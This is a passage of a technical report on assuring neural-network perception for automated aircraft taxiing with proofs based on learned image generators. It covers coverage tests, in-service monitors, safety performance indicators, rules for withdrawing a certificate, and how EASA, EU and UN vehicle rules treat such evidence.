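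This mistake is easy to make with distillation, because the small copy imitates the large generator. If a photograph lies within $d_1$ of an image from the large generator, and the copy's image for the same inputs is never more than $d_2$ from the original's, then the photograph lies within $d_1+d_2$ of an image from the copy. But $d_2$ has to be the largest difference between the two generators' images, and distillation reduces the average difference. Measuring the distance from photographs to the copy's own images avoids relying on $d_2$.

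Changing the latent region affects the two premises in opposite ways. If the team shrinks the region, the existing proof still holds for what remains, but some photographs may no longer have a match in it. If the team widens the region, every existing match remains, but the proof doesn't cover the added part.

The record for each certificate should therefore include checksums of both networks' weights, their numerical precision, the image-processing code, the states $S$, the latent region $Z$, the distance $d$ and how the team measured it, the version of the verification tool, and the list of held-out images. EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires qualification of every new version of an off-line support tool. Any change to a generator's weights or latent region should count as a new version.

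| Change | What remains valid | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained perception network | Pixel coverage, if the aircraft still visits the same states | Proof and behaviour gaps |
| Retrained or newly distilled generator | The held-out images, if nobody trained on them | Proof, coverage and behaviour gaps |
| New camera, lens or cropping | The proof about generated images | Coverage, behaviour gaps and monitor tests |
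| New site | The proof, if the runway is at least as wide | Position survey, coverage and behaviour gaps |
| New paint or surface on the same runway | The proof | Coverage and behaviour gaps |
| Different command rate or aircraft dynamics | Pixel coverage, for the same camera position and states | Proof |

*Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) discusses reusing a qualified tool through change impact analysis, the process of working out what a change affects. This suits a program where an engineer can trace the effect of editing a line of code. But retraining can alter every weight in a generator, so one retrained to produce snow scenes may become worse at producing dusk scenes. The team therefore has to repeat the coverage test in every condition after retraining.

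### Monitors during operation

Some changes are unplanned, such as a scratched lens or a camera mount that works loose and begins to vibrate. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor key assumptions about the system and its environment throughout operation, and to mitigate the risk if one fails. In their example, a car with a daylight-only pedestrian detector measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The key assumption for a conditional certificate is that each camera image has a match within $d$, which a light sensor cannot measure.

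The most direct monitor repeats the coverage test on board and raises an alarm at every miss. An independent instrument supplies the aircraft's position during the original test, but in service the monitor may have only the perception network's estimate. If the generator is accurate, a wrong estimate usually produces a poor match and so an alarm. But with the cancelling faults, a wrong estimate produces a perfect match, and the team needs a sufficiently accurate second position source to reveal the error.

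The search must also finish 20 times a second. Stopping it early is safe, as in the coverage test, but causes false alarms. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, is a faster alternative because it needs only one pass. A large rebuilding error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But the autoencoder rebuilds the image from its own latent values instead of from $Z$, so it may accurately rebuild a photograph that the generator cannot produce.

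Other monitors compute an out-of-distribution score, which measures how unusual an image is compared with the training images. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)} .$$

Here $h(x)$ is a list of features that a network computes from the image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those features over the training images. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ is large. However, an image can resemble the training images and still have no match among the generator's outputs. In the taxiing study, the small generator with mode collapse never drew a centreline dash, but a monitor of this type would not have raised an alarm at one.

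Hodge and colleagues review these detectors and find several weaknesses that matter here:

- They do worse on images that differ subtly from the training data than on obviously foreign ones. One method detected subtle cases with over 90% accuracy, but its users had to supply the names of the unfamiliar classes. Even then, that is a long way from the 0.1% miss rate that the worked example needed.
- They react to features that don't matter. A robot that learned in buildings with white ceilings may become uncertain under a black one.
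- An unfamiliar image can be harmless, and a familiar one can be dangerous if the network never learned to handle it.
- Few of the papers report running times, and fewer still consider the worst case.

A team can reduce false alarms by waiting for several unusual frames in a row. At 20 frames a second, waiting for five takes a quarter of a second, during which the aircraft moves 1.25 metres. The team can use the staged runs from the worked example to choose the alarm threshold.

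An alarm that checks one image at a time cannot reveal a change in the mix of conditions. Suppose 3% of wet-runway images and 0.1% of dry ones lack a match. If wet operation rises from 5% to 20% of the total, the overall miss rate rises from 0.25% to 0.68%, although the generator is no worse in either condition. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts for perception components that separate assumptions about how often a situation occurs from guarantees about failures in that situation. Both are updated from field data, and each contract combines them into an overall risk contribution.

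### Safety performance indicators

Each safety performance indicator under UL 4600 compares a metric with a threshold and ties the result to a particular claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as incidents, from leading ones, which give warning before a loss. UL 4600 doesn't allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it requires the developer to record which configuration each piece of data came from.

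For the taxiing aircraft, the indicators could be:

| Metric | Type | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with an unmatched frame, by condition | Leading | Coverage |
| Share of runs with a behaviour gap above $b$ | Leading | Behaviour match |
| Disagreement between two position sources | Leading | Correct state |
| Unmatched runs in which the monitor raised no alarm | Leading | Monitoring |
| Departures from the runway | Lagging | The safety requirement itself |

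Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add the number of operations over which the operator counts events. Their example is also an aircraft that taxis by camera. They turn its target of $10^{-6}$ runway departures per taxi operation into an indicator that allows at most one departure in a million operations. This is a weak statistical test, because an aircraft exactly on target would exceed the limit in 26% of sets of a million operations, and one with twice the permitted rate would stay within it in 41%.

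Dividing the indicator by context can also hide an excessive number of departures across the fleet. For a context that makes up a tenth of operations, Denney and Pai reduce the exposure to 100,000 operations and keep the limit of one departure. If ten such contexts each had that limit, the fleet could have ten departures in a million operations without exceeding any context's limit, so the operator also needs the overall indicator.

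Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. They propose "meta-SPIs" to detect this, for example by counting losses that occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator. If an aircraft leaves the runway while every coverage indicator is within its limit, either the fault lies outside the perception network or the indicators have a gap, and the team has to find out which.

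### A rule for withdrawing the certificate

Indicators are of little use unless somebody has decided beforehand what to do about them. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lower speeds to grounding the fleet. The taxiing aircraft could have the following rule, which the developer writes into the safety case before entry into service:

1. If the network issues a command outside the proven range on a frame that has a match, withdraw the certificate for every aircraft. A correct proof rules this out, so a single confirmed case means that the proof, the recorded state or the version record is wrong.
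2. If an aircraft's checksums differ from the record, withdraw the certificate for that aircraft.
3. After an unmatched run, suspend automated taxiing in that condition until engineers have examined the images.
4. Withdraw the certificate for the whole operational design domain when recent runs no longer support the claimed rate of unmatched runs.

The fourth part needs a numerical threshold, and the choice depends on whether the team should keep or withdraw the certificate when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the safety case claims that at most 1% of runs contain an unmatched frame, and the team reviews independent runs in blocks of 300. The team could withdraw the certificate only when a block gives strong evidence against the claim, which requires at least seven runs with an unmatched frame. A generator exactly at the 1% limit would then lose its certificate in about 3% of blocks. But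 if the true rate were 3%, a block would still have a 20% chance of passing.

Under the stricter version, the certificate remains valid only while the data support the claim with 95% confidence. With 300 runs, that allows no unmatched runs, so even a very good generator, with a true unmatched rate of 0.1%, would fail in 26% of blocks. Larger blocks solve most of this problem. In 3,000 runs, the team can accept up to 20 unmatched ones and still support the 1% claim, and the same generator would almost never exceed that number. A large fleet can therefore use the stricter version, while a small one has to accept either frequent suspensions or a longer wait before it notices a decline.

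Withdrawing the certificate doesn't always ground the aircraft. A pilot can taxi it, or the network can stay in use if the other evidence is sufficient without the certificate. To restore the certificate, the team has to find the cause, repeat whatever the change table requires and test on new held-out images.

The operator will also have reasons to loosen the rule. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators relax safety measures to improve performance, see no accidents, and relax them further. If a monitor on a busy runway stops an aircraft every day for a harmless shadow, somebody will soon propose a higher threshold. For the monitor that measures distance from the generated images, any threshold above $d$ lets the aircraft continue on images that the proof does not cover, so the operator should need a new proof before raising it.

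## What aviation authorities ask for

An operator can't use automated taxiing until an aviation authority has approved it. European requirements for learned components are still largely proposals, and the industry standard meant to accompany them is a draft. A developer who starts a verification project today has to work from these texts, and a conditional certificate fits some of the requirements in them much better than others.

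### Binding rules, proposals and guidance

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding and has been in force since 1 August 2024, although its obligations apply in phases. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. The Act also amends the EU's basic aviation law, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), so aircraft manufacturers will probably meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules, which EASA drafts.

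EASA published its first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance, which are methods that EASA recognises as satisfying a requirement. The specifications are generic, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned year for that proposal, but it was not yet on EASA's list of consultations in late July.

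EASA's concept paper on AI gives guidance ahead of these rules. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. The proposed Issue 3 adds advanced automation and more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry standard together, so it has two names, ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), based on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

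In May 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing guidance on learned components. That month, NASA published *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) to inform that guidance. These recommendations are not FAA policy. They identify relevant kinds of evidence but do not specify how much is enough for a given level of risk.

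| Document | Standing | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding | In force, obligations phased |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Comments closed on 10 March 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned | Not open for comment by late July 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
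| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft industry standard | Still under development in June 2026 |
| NASA recommendations | Advice to the FAA and industry | Published in May 2024 |

The ordinary aircraft safety assessment still applies alongside these. A developer has to work out what would happen if the taxiing function failed and how severe the result would be, whether or not the function contains a neural network.

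### How critical a learned component may be

The draft of ED-324 applies only up to design assurance level C, the level for a major failure condition. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that a team can't use the standard if the hazard assessment gives the learned part a higher level. In the worked example, leaving the runway at taxiing speed was assumed to be a major event, so the network would only just qualify. If the authority classed the event as hazardous, the standard would not cover the network, however good the generator was. The developer should settle this classification before paying for a thousand hours of verification.

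A developer might avoid the limit by protecting the aircraft with a component that isn't learned. Aviation practice can allow a component a lower assurance level when an independent component guards against its errors. For the taxiing aircraft, a satellite-positioning receiver with a surveyed map could trigger the brakes near the runway's edge. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a similar structure, in which software assesses the neural network's plan and can switch to a backup planner. An autoencoder that checks camera images would be a weaker choice because it is also learned, so the same limit would apply to it.

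EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system assists a person. At Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, such as a network that steers while a pilot watches. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention, such as a network that steers an aircraft with nobody ready to take over.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. His account is second-hand, but EASA says in the same publication that it will initially limit the criticality of AI systems. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the sole decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work.

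The developer could aim for Level 1 instead, where the network only suggests a steering angle to the pilot. This would probably be easier to approve but would remove much of the value of the certificate. Katz and colleagues' proof assumes that a fixed rule turns the network's estimates into a steering angle and that the aircraft obeys it once a second. A pilot reacts late, ignores some suggestions and corrects others, so the computed paths would no longer describe where the aircraft can go. Only the bound on the suggested angle for each generated image would still hold.

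The first European applications may well be of this advisory kind. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected systems that warn of runway overruns to come first, followed by traffic detection. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes visual landing, runway-incursion detection and visual traffic detection among EASA's use cases.

Cofer was more cautious about images in 2023. He proposed starting either with functions whose failure has only minor effects, where testing against requirements might be enough, or with simple networks, which might be acceptable even at level A. Simple networks, as he defined them, have a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, and he explicitly excluded images. He expected complex networks would not yet satisfy the objectives. Verification tools have since improved, but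 the braking problem that Akinwande and colleagues fully resolved used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

In the taxiing study, joining the generator to the perception network gives a network with four bounded numerical inputs, the form that Cofer considered verifiable. But the aircraft carries the perception network without the generator, and that network takes 128 pixel values from a camera. The four inputs describe those pixels only if the adequacy claim is true, so an applicant who presented the joined network as a low-complexity component would be assuming the claim that needs evidence.

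### Data that represent the operating conditions

Authorities and their advisers agree that data must represent the conditions in which a system will operate. According to EASA's description in Halldale, NPA 2025-07 would require organisations to define each system's operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also need traceable data, quality controls and independence between the data sets. Agogino and colleagues ask for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

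A data set can have some of these properties without the others. The taxiing study's evenly spread positions cover the runway's edge well but don't represent a normal taxi run. A simulator supplied the position labels, so they are exact, but the images are incomplete for any ODD that includes rain. If a survey crew later photographed the real runway in every kind of weather but measured the aircraft's position with an error of half a metre, their data would be more complete than the study's but less accurate.

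EASA points out that the behaviour of a machine-learning model can't be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. This applies to the generator as much as to the perception network, so for a conditional certificate the developer has to meet the requirement for both. An assessor who asks how the developer selected and labelled the perception network's training images should ask the same about the generator's training images, and should also ask whether the two sets share gaps.

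The operational design domain (ODD) is hard to specify. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA requires an ODD but gives developers no further guidance on how to define one. The NASA recommendations by Agogino and colleagues offer a little more. They describe a component's ODD as an abstract description of its input space, captured in its requirements and expressed through parameters. For the whole system, the operating environment includes all foreseeable conditions.

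The physical latent variables that Akinwande and colleagues use come closer to such a description than those of an ordinary GAN, because a requirement can state a range of light levels. In either case, the requirements have to come before the generator, because they must cover foreseeable conditions, such as rain at an airport, even if the generator can't produce them.

Neither EASA's September 2026 paper nor SAE and EUROCAE's presentation of their draft addresses images from a learned generator. Cofer comes closest by suggesting two techniques for learned components. In manifold-based testing, engineers compute the lower-dimensional surface around which real inputs concentrate and use it to guide their tests. A generator's set of images is a learned version of such a surface. Cofer also asks whether engineers could measure the completeness of training data in "scenario space" instead of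 pixel space, by describing scenes in a scripting language and rendering them. This could help engineers list the conditions for the coverage test, but the rendered images would need the same comparison with real ones.

Flight tests can provide that comparison. Dubois's article shows the company Daedalean testing its landing guidance in an Eclipse jet. A developer of a taxiing system could use similar flights to collect held-out images, if an independent instrument recorded the aircraft's position for each one. The images would have to come from the same camera, in the same mounting, as in the certified system. Good guidance during a flight would not be enough by itself, because a network could work well on real images even if the generator used in its proof omits half of them.

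### Formal proof as evidence

Authorities are open to formal methods for learned components. Agogino and colleagues list formal methods for specifying, analysing and checking properties among the relevant kinds of evidence. In Europe, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied these methods in a joint project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), and published the result in April 2023. Cofer, presenting the work for Collins, says it aimed to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of key certification objectives.

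ForMuLA mapped applications of formal methods to EASA's assurance objectives and demonstrated them on a network that estimates how long a piece of equipment can continue to work (its remaining useful life). The team checked the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, a rise in measured wear shouldn't increase a part's estimated life. The team also assessed how well the methods scale to larger problems.

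Even ForMuLA used statistical methods to verify the quality of the data and kept formal methods for the properties of the network. A conditional certificate calls for the same division, with formal methods for its margin premise and statistical methods for its coverage premise. ForMuLA is a useful precedent for the proof but helps much less with coverage. It estimates remaining useful life from numerical measurements, so it doesn't need a second network to define what an input looks like.

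A proof about numerical inputs can reveal important faults. Cofer describes how the verification tool Marabou was used to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found unintended behaviour in one case, where the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An engineer can reconstruct that encounter from a few numbers. If the analysis used a generative model to produce images, the engineer would also have to check whether a real camera could produce the image that caused the failure.

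Cofer identifies three properties that a developer should demonstrate to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. A conditional certificate addresses each to a different extent.

| Property | Question | What the taxiing certificate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | How does the network respond to inputs inside the ODD that lie between its training examples? | An answer for every generated image, including those between training examples, but for a real image only if it has a match |
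| Stability | Can a small disturbance to an input cause a large change in the output? | No answer for pixel noise, because the proof has no margin |
| Robustness | How does the network respond near the boundary of the ODD? | An answer for positions near the runway's edge, but none for the limits of light and weather |

Generalisation is the certificate's best contribution, and adding a margin would give an answer on stability as well.

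Robustness is harder to argue for, because generators tend to be worst in the unusual conditions where it matters most. Katz and colleagues had a good reason to cut the edge of the latent range, but an assessor who wants evidence about unusual conditions would object that the proof does not cover them. The developer would have to show that the removed part corresponds to no permitted operating condition, or test any such conditions with real images.

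Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of the development process accompanied by verifiable statements of fact. For a conditional certificate, the product is the verification tool's output. An applicant can state that "the aircraft stays on the runway for every image that this generator produces from this latent region," because this can be verified by repeating the proof. To state that "the aircraft stays on the runway in daylight," the applicant also needs to include the coverage measurements, because that claim can't be verified from the tool's output alone.

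### The taxiing certificate against these requirements

Katz and colleagues were doing research, not applying for approval, so gaps are to be expected. The table compares their published certificate with the main demands above.

| Demand | Taxiing study | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training that ends before service | Met | Nothing |
| Assurance level C or lower | Met if leaving the runway is at most a major event | An agreed hazard classification |
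| A defined operational domain | Partly met, with positions and headings but no range of weather or light | Conditions stated in ordinary terms |
| Data that represent that domain | Not met, because all images come from a simulator | Photographs from the real camera in each condition |
| Independent data sets | Not met for the generator's fidelity, measured on its training images | Held-out real images |
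| Evidence of generalisation | Met for generated images only | A coverage bound for real images |
| Evidence of stability | Not met | A proof with a margin |
| Verification on the aircraft's hardware | Outside the study | Tests of the installed software |
| Monitoring in service | Outside the study | Performance indicators and a procedure for updates |

Most of the missing items concern the real camera and the real runway. A faster verification tool would help only with stability, where the developer needs a proof with a margin. The other items require photographs, surveys and flight hours, which the developer should budget for from the start.

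ED-324 would also define the learned component to include more than the network. SAE International and EUROCAE define a machine-learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. For the taxiing aircraft, that includes the image-processing software. An error in the software's brightness adjustment would change every image that reaches the network, and the proof does not cover that step.

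The generator stays outside the constituent as long as engineers use it only on the ground. EASA says an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If people rely on unchecked output for work that affects safety, EASA expects the developer to qualify the tool, more rigorously where the risk is greater. A generator used in a proof falls into the second case, because a coverage test examines only a sample of real images and so doesn't fully verify the generator's output. Waller lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate area of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, and requirements for learned generators could reasonably appear there.

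The generator becomes part of the airborne system if the aircraft carries it, for example in a monitor that searches for a match to each camera image. The first issue of ED-324 would then cover it only if its training counts as supervised. The small generator in the taxiing study probably qualifies, because it learned to reproduce a given image for each set of inputs. It is less clear whether a GAN trained against a discriminator does. Many autoencoders learn without labels, which would put them outside the standard, although EASA's proposal deals with both supervised and unsupervised learning.

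The two organisations also treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they describe safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds, so a network can be "correct" if it stays within a permitted error rate. This makes their position easier to reconcile with a claim that at most 1% of runs contain an unmatched image. They also allow qualification with open problem reports, which record known faults. A developer who finds that the generator produces poor images of wet runways could record the problem and restrict automated taxiing to dry surfaces, but only if the aircraft can detect when the surface is wet.

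EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work contains no example of an approved proof that depends on a learned generator. One may still exist, because the account covers rules, guidance and research rather than individual products. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid late surprises. It suggests that authorities ask about operational limits, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring before they discuss a detailed route to approval.

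At such a meeting about the taxiing aircraft, the developer could present the list of operating conditions, the proposed hazard classification, the distance $d$ that the proof will tolerate and the permitted share $e$ of unmatched images. The authority may reject the list because it leaves out standing water, or ask for a separate $e$ near the runway's edge. Either change takes little work at that stage. After the final proof, adding standing water could require a new generator, a new set of held-out photographs and another thousand hours of computing.

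## What road-vehicle authorities ask for

Road-vehicle authorities have written criteria for judging whether a simulation is reliable enough for a stated use, a process they call credibility assessment. The European Union has had rules for these assessments since 2022, and the United Nations has since drafted similar requirements. A developer whose certificate depends on a learned generator can check which of the criteria a generator can meet.

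### The rules and their status in 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must supply documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it poses no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The credibility assessment is in Part 4 of Annex III.

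The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged. Driverless vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the Commission is lifting that limit first for valet parking.

Valet parking may also be the best road use for a conditional certificate, because the car drives at no more than 30 km/h, often in a place engineers can photograph almost completely. In one of the new tests, engineers place the smallest road user the car can detect at up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. A proof could cover all the positions in between if the generator renders the object correctly in each.

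The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, and countries may put it into their own law.

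Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an earlier expected date, about a month after the article's publication.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and must monitor its vehicles after deployment. It must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria".

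The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says that its texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. His remarks are in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a register of documents on vehicle rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft GTR sets no single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for a weak argument about its simulator by passing a standard test.

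The credibility rules grew out of earlier UN guidelines on assessing automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) records that the drafting group received a proposal in July 2024 to turn those guidelines into provisions on virtual testing. The criteria may soon apply to other vehicles too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to use the automated-driving regulation as the model for virtual testing in other vehicle rules.

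In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began updating that guidance in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The update may include chapters on safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies". A chapter on safety cases would not make them compulsory, and developers can still choose whether to follow UL 4600. California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before they test or deploy driverless cars on public roads.

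The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations.

| Rules | Is a safety case mandatory? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer must document the absence of unreasonable risk | In force, amended in March 2026 |
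| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| UN GTR No. 26 | Yes, where a country puts it into national law | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Depends on regulations under the Act | Passed in 2024 |
| US federal guidance | No | Comments on the update open until July 2027 |

### The European credibility assessment, step by step

The European Commission wants to know what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer collects the answers in a "simulation handbook". In outline, the work runs as follows:

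1. Describe the whole simulation, the purpose of the tests, the assumptions and the known limitations. State how accurate the simulation has to be and justify the permitted difference from real results.
2. Decide how critical the simulation is, based on the possible harm to people and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system. A critical simulation needs the full assessment.
3. Keep every version used to produce evidence for approval, and trace each result to the version that produced it. Document the data, the calibration and the competence of the people involved.
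4. Verify the software. This includes looking for bugs, estimating numerical errors, searching the inputs for combinations that give unrealistic behaviour, and finding out which parameters affect the results most.
5. Validate the simulation by comparing it with the real world, using measures and thresholds from the first step.
6. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and work out how much uncertainty this creates in the results. Add safety margins where necessary.

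The outcome is an "envelope", the range of uses for which the manufacturer may rely on the simulation. The authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests on the complete simulation.

In step 5, the measures can be counts, such as a detection rate, or quantities that change over time, such as speed or when braking begins. Suppose a manufacturer runs 40 valet-parking tests with a child-sized dummy and repeats each in simulation. In the worst pair, the real car starts braking 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one. At 30 km/h the car travels 1.7 metres in that time, so the manufacturer could subtract 1.7 metres from the final gap between car and dummy in every simulated test. A simulated car that stops 1.5 metres short of the dummy would then fail.

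By the conformal prediction argument, the next test drawn from the same conditions has at least a 40 in 41 chance of staying within the 0.2 seconds. The European text leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify the measures and thresholds, and doesn't prescribe this or any other calculation. A conditional certificate narrows the choice, because the threshold has to be the distance $d$ or the output change $b$ that the proof allows.

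The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the team's experience and expertise with its own. An assessor who doubts that the team understands generative models therefore has to find the weakness in the documents or in a physical test.

### The criteria applied to a generator

Part 4 applies to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain" used to validate an automated driving system. It doesn't mention learned models, but a generator used in a proof is a model of what the camera sees, so a cautious developer would assume that the assessment applies.

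| European criterion | What it means for a generator | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable versions | Store the weights and latent region behind each proof | Good |
| Confidence in outside suppliers | Explain why a purchased pretrained model is sound | Good, but the supplier may keep its training images secret |
| Documented calibration | Describe the training images and the training procedure | Good |
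| Repeatable random models | Record the latent values behind each image | Good |
| No software flaws | Check the image processing and the numerical precision | Partial, because no exact solution exists for a picture of a runway |
| Search for unrealistic behaviour | Examine the whole latent region | Partial, because someone has to define "unrealistic" |
| Uncertainty of critical parameters | Put ranges on the generator's important weights | Poor |
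| Validation of components | Test the camera, weather and scene separately | Poor for an ordinary GAN |
| Validation of the complete simulation | Measure coverage and behaviour gaps with real images | Good |
| Declared envelope | List the conditions in which the measurements support the generator | Good, if the real images cover them |

A small generator could be checked for unrealistic behaviour more thoroughly than a physical simulator. Engineers can only sample a rendering engine's settings, whereas a verification tool can bound a small network's output over its entire input range. Katz and colleagues noticed the artefacts at the edge of their latent range by looking at images. A verification tool could instead prove simple properties, such as that the runway is never brighter than its centreline, and report any region where a property fails.

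The requirement on parameters fits generative models badly because the European Commission defines a model parameter as a value that engineers infer from real data because nobody can observe it directly. In a camera simulator, this could be a handful of lens and exposure settings, but all of the roughly 230,000 weights in the small taxiing generator meet the definition. An assessor would learn nothing about wet runways from a confidence interval for one weight.

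A developer could train several generators from different random starting points and different samples of the photographs, then compare their images. This would also partly meet the requirement to estimate the uncertainty in the model's structure, for which the Commission suggests comparing different modelling approaches. But five generators trained only on dry runways would agree closely, so the developer would report a small uncertainty even though none of them could generate a puddle.

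The text asks manufacturers to separate variation they can't reduce from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge. For the taxiing aircraft, changing daylight is variation they can't reduce, while the missing puddle reflects a lack of knowledge. Latent variables can represent the daylight, but no range of latent values represents a condition the generator never learned.

The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios for the simulation to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", a requirement that is hard for any simulator to meet and especially hard for a generator. With a physical camera model, geometry gives a reason to extrapolate. If the model draws a concrete pillar at the right size from 5 and 20 metres, it will probably do so from 30. A generator trained on views from 5 to 20 metres may interpolate well, but nothing in its construction makes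 the pillar shrink correctly beyond that range. Its developer should make no claims outside the conditions in the held-out real images, and should state this limit in the envelope in terms of places, weather and light, not latent values.

After approval, the manufacturer must report within a month if a vehicle operates outside its ODD. Camera images that a simulation can't reproduce are not on the list of reportable events, so a car could record thousands of them in a permitted car park without triggering a report. The developer would have to rely on its own safety performance indicators to notice them.

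The UN rules create a further risk when the assessor checks the manufacturer's work. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains that assessors may run their confirmatory tests virtually if the tests are within the scope and capability of the simulation. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's generator, both sets of tests will omit whatever it omits. For a learned generator, at least some of the confirmatory tests therefore need a real camera, in conditions the assessor chooses.

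The UN group may take up related questions in its next programme of work, planned for 2026 to 2028. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission paper on further credibility and testing provisions, and a Japanese paper on driving systems that use a single AI model for the whole task. Japan's concerns include limited insight into the model's decisions, the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, and poor reproducibility. The first two apply equally to a learned simulator, but reproducibility is easier to achieve in a simulator because a stored generator gives the same image for the same inputs.

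### Whether comparison with real tests is enough

Oefinger and colleagues argue that the existing credibility procedures can't simply be extended to generative world models. Engineers build a conventional simulator from parts, such as a sensor model and a set of traffic rules, and can check each part against physics or recorded data. A world model learns all of these together. It also generates events for which no recording exists, so Oefinger and colleagues call its gap from reality "immeasurable".

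The opposing view is that an authority needs to know only whether the simulation's results match reality in enough well-chosen tests, not whether engineers wrote its equations or a network learned them. The European rules leave room for this view. They list several ways to validate a simulation, from separate sensor and vehicle models up to the integrated system, and require "one or more" of them, so a manufacturer could apparently validate only the integrated system.

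The opposing view is mostly right about generators of single images, because the coverage test measures the gap directly. "Immeasurable" describes the gap better for long generated videos. If a generated pedestrian steps into the road where the recorded one waited, the two videos soon show different events, and engineers learn little about the simulator by comparing them frame by frame. Conventional simulators also produce unrecorded events, but engineers can still check the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's braking separately.

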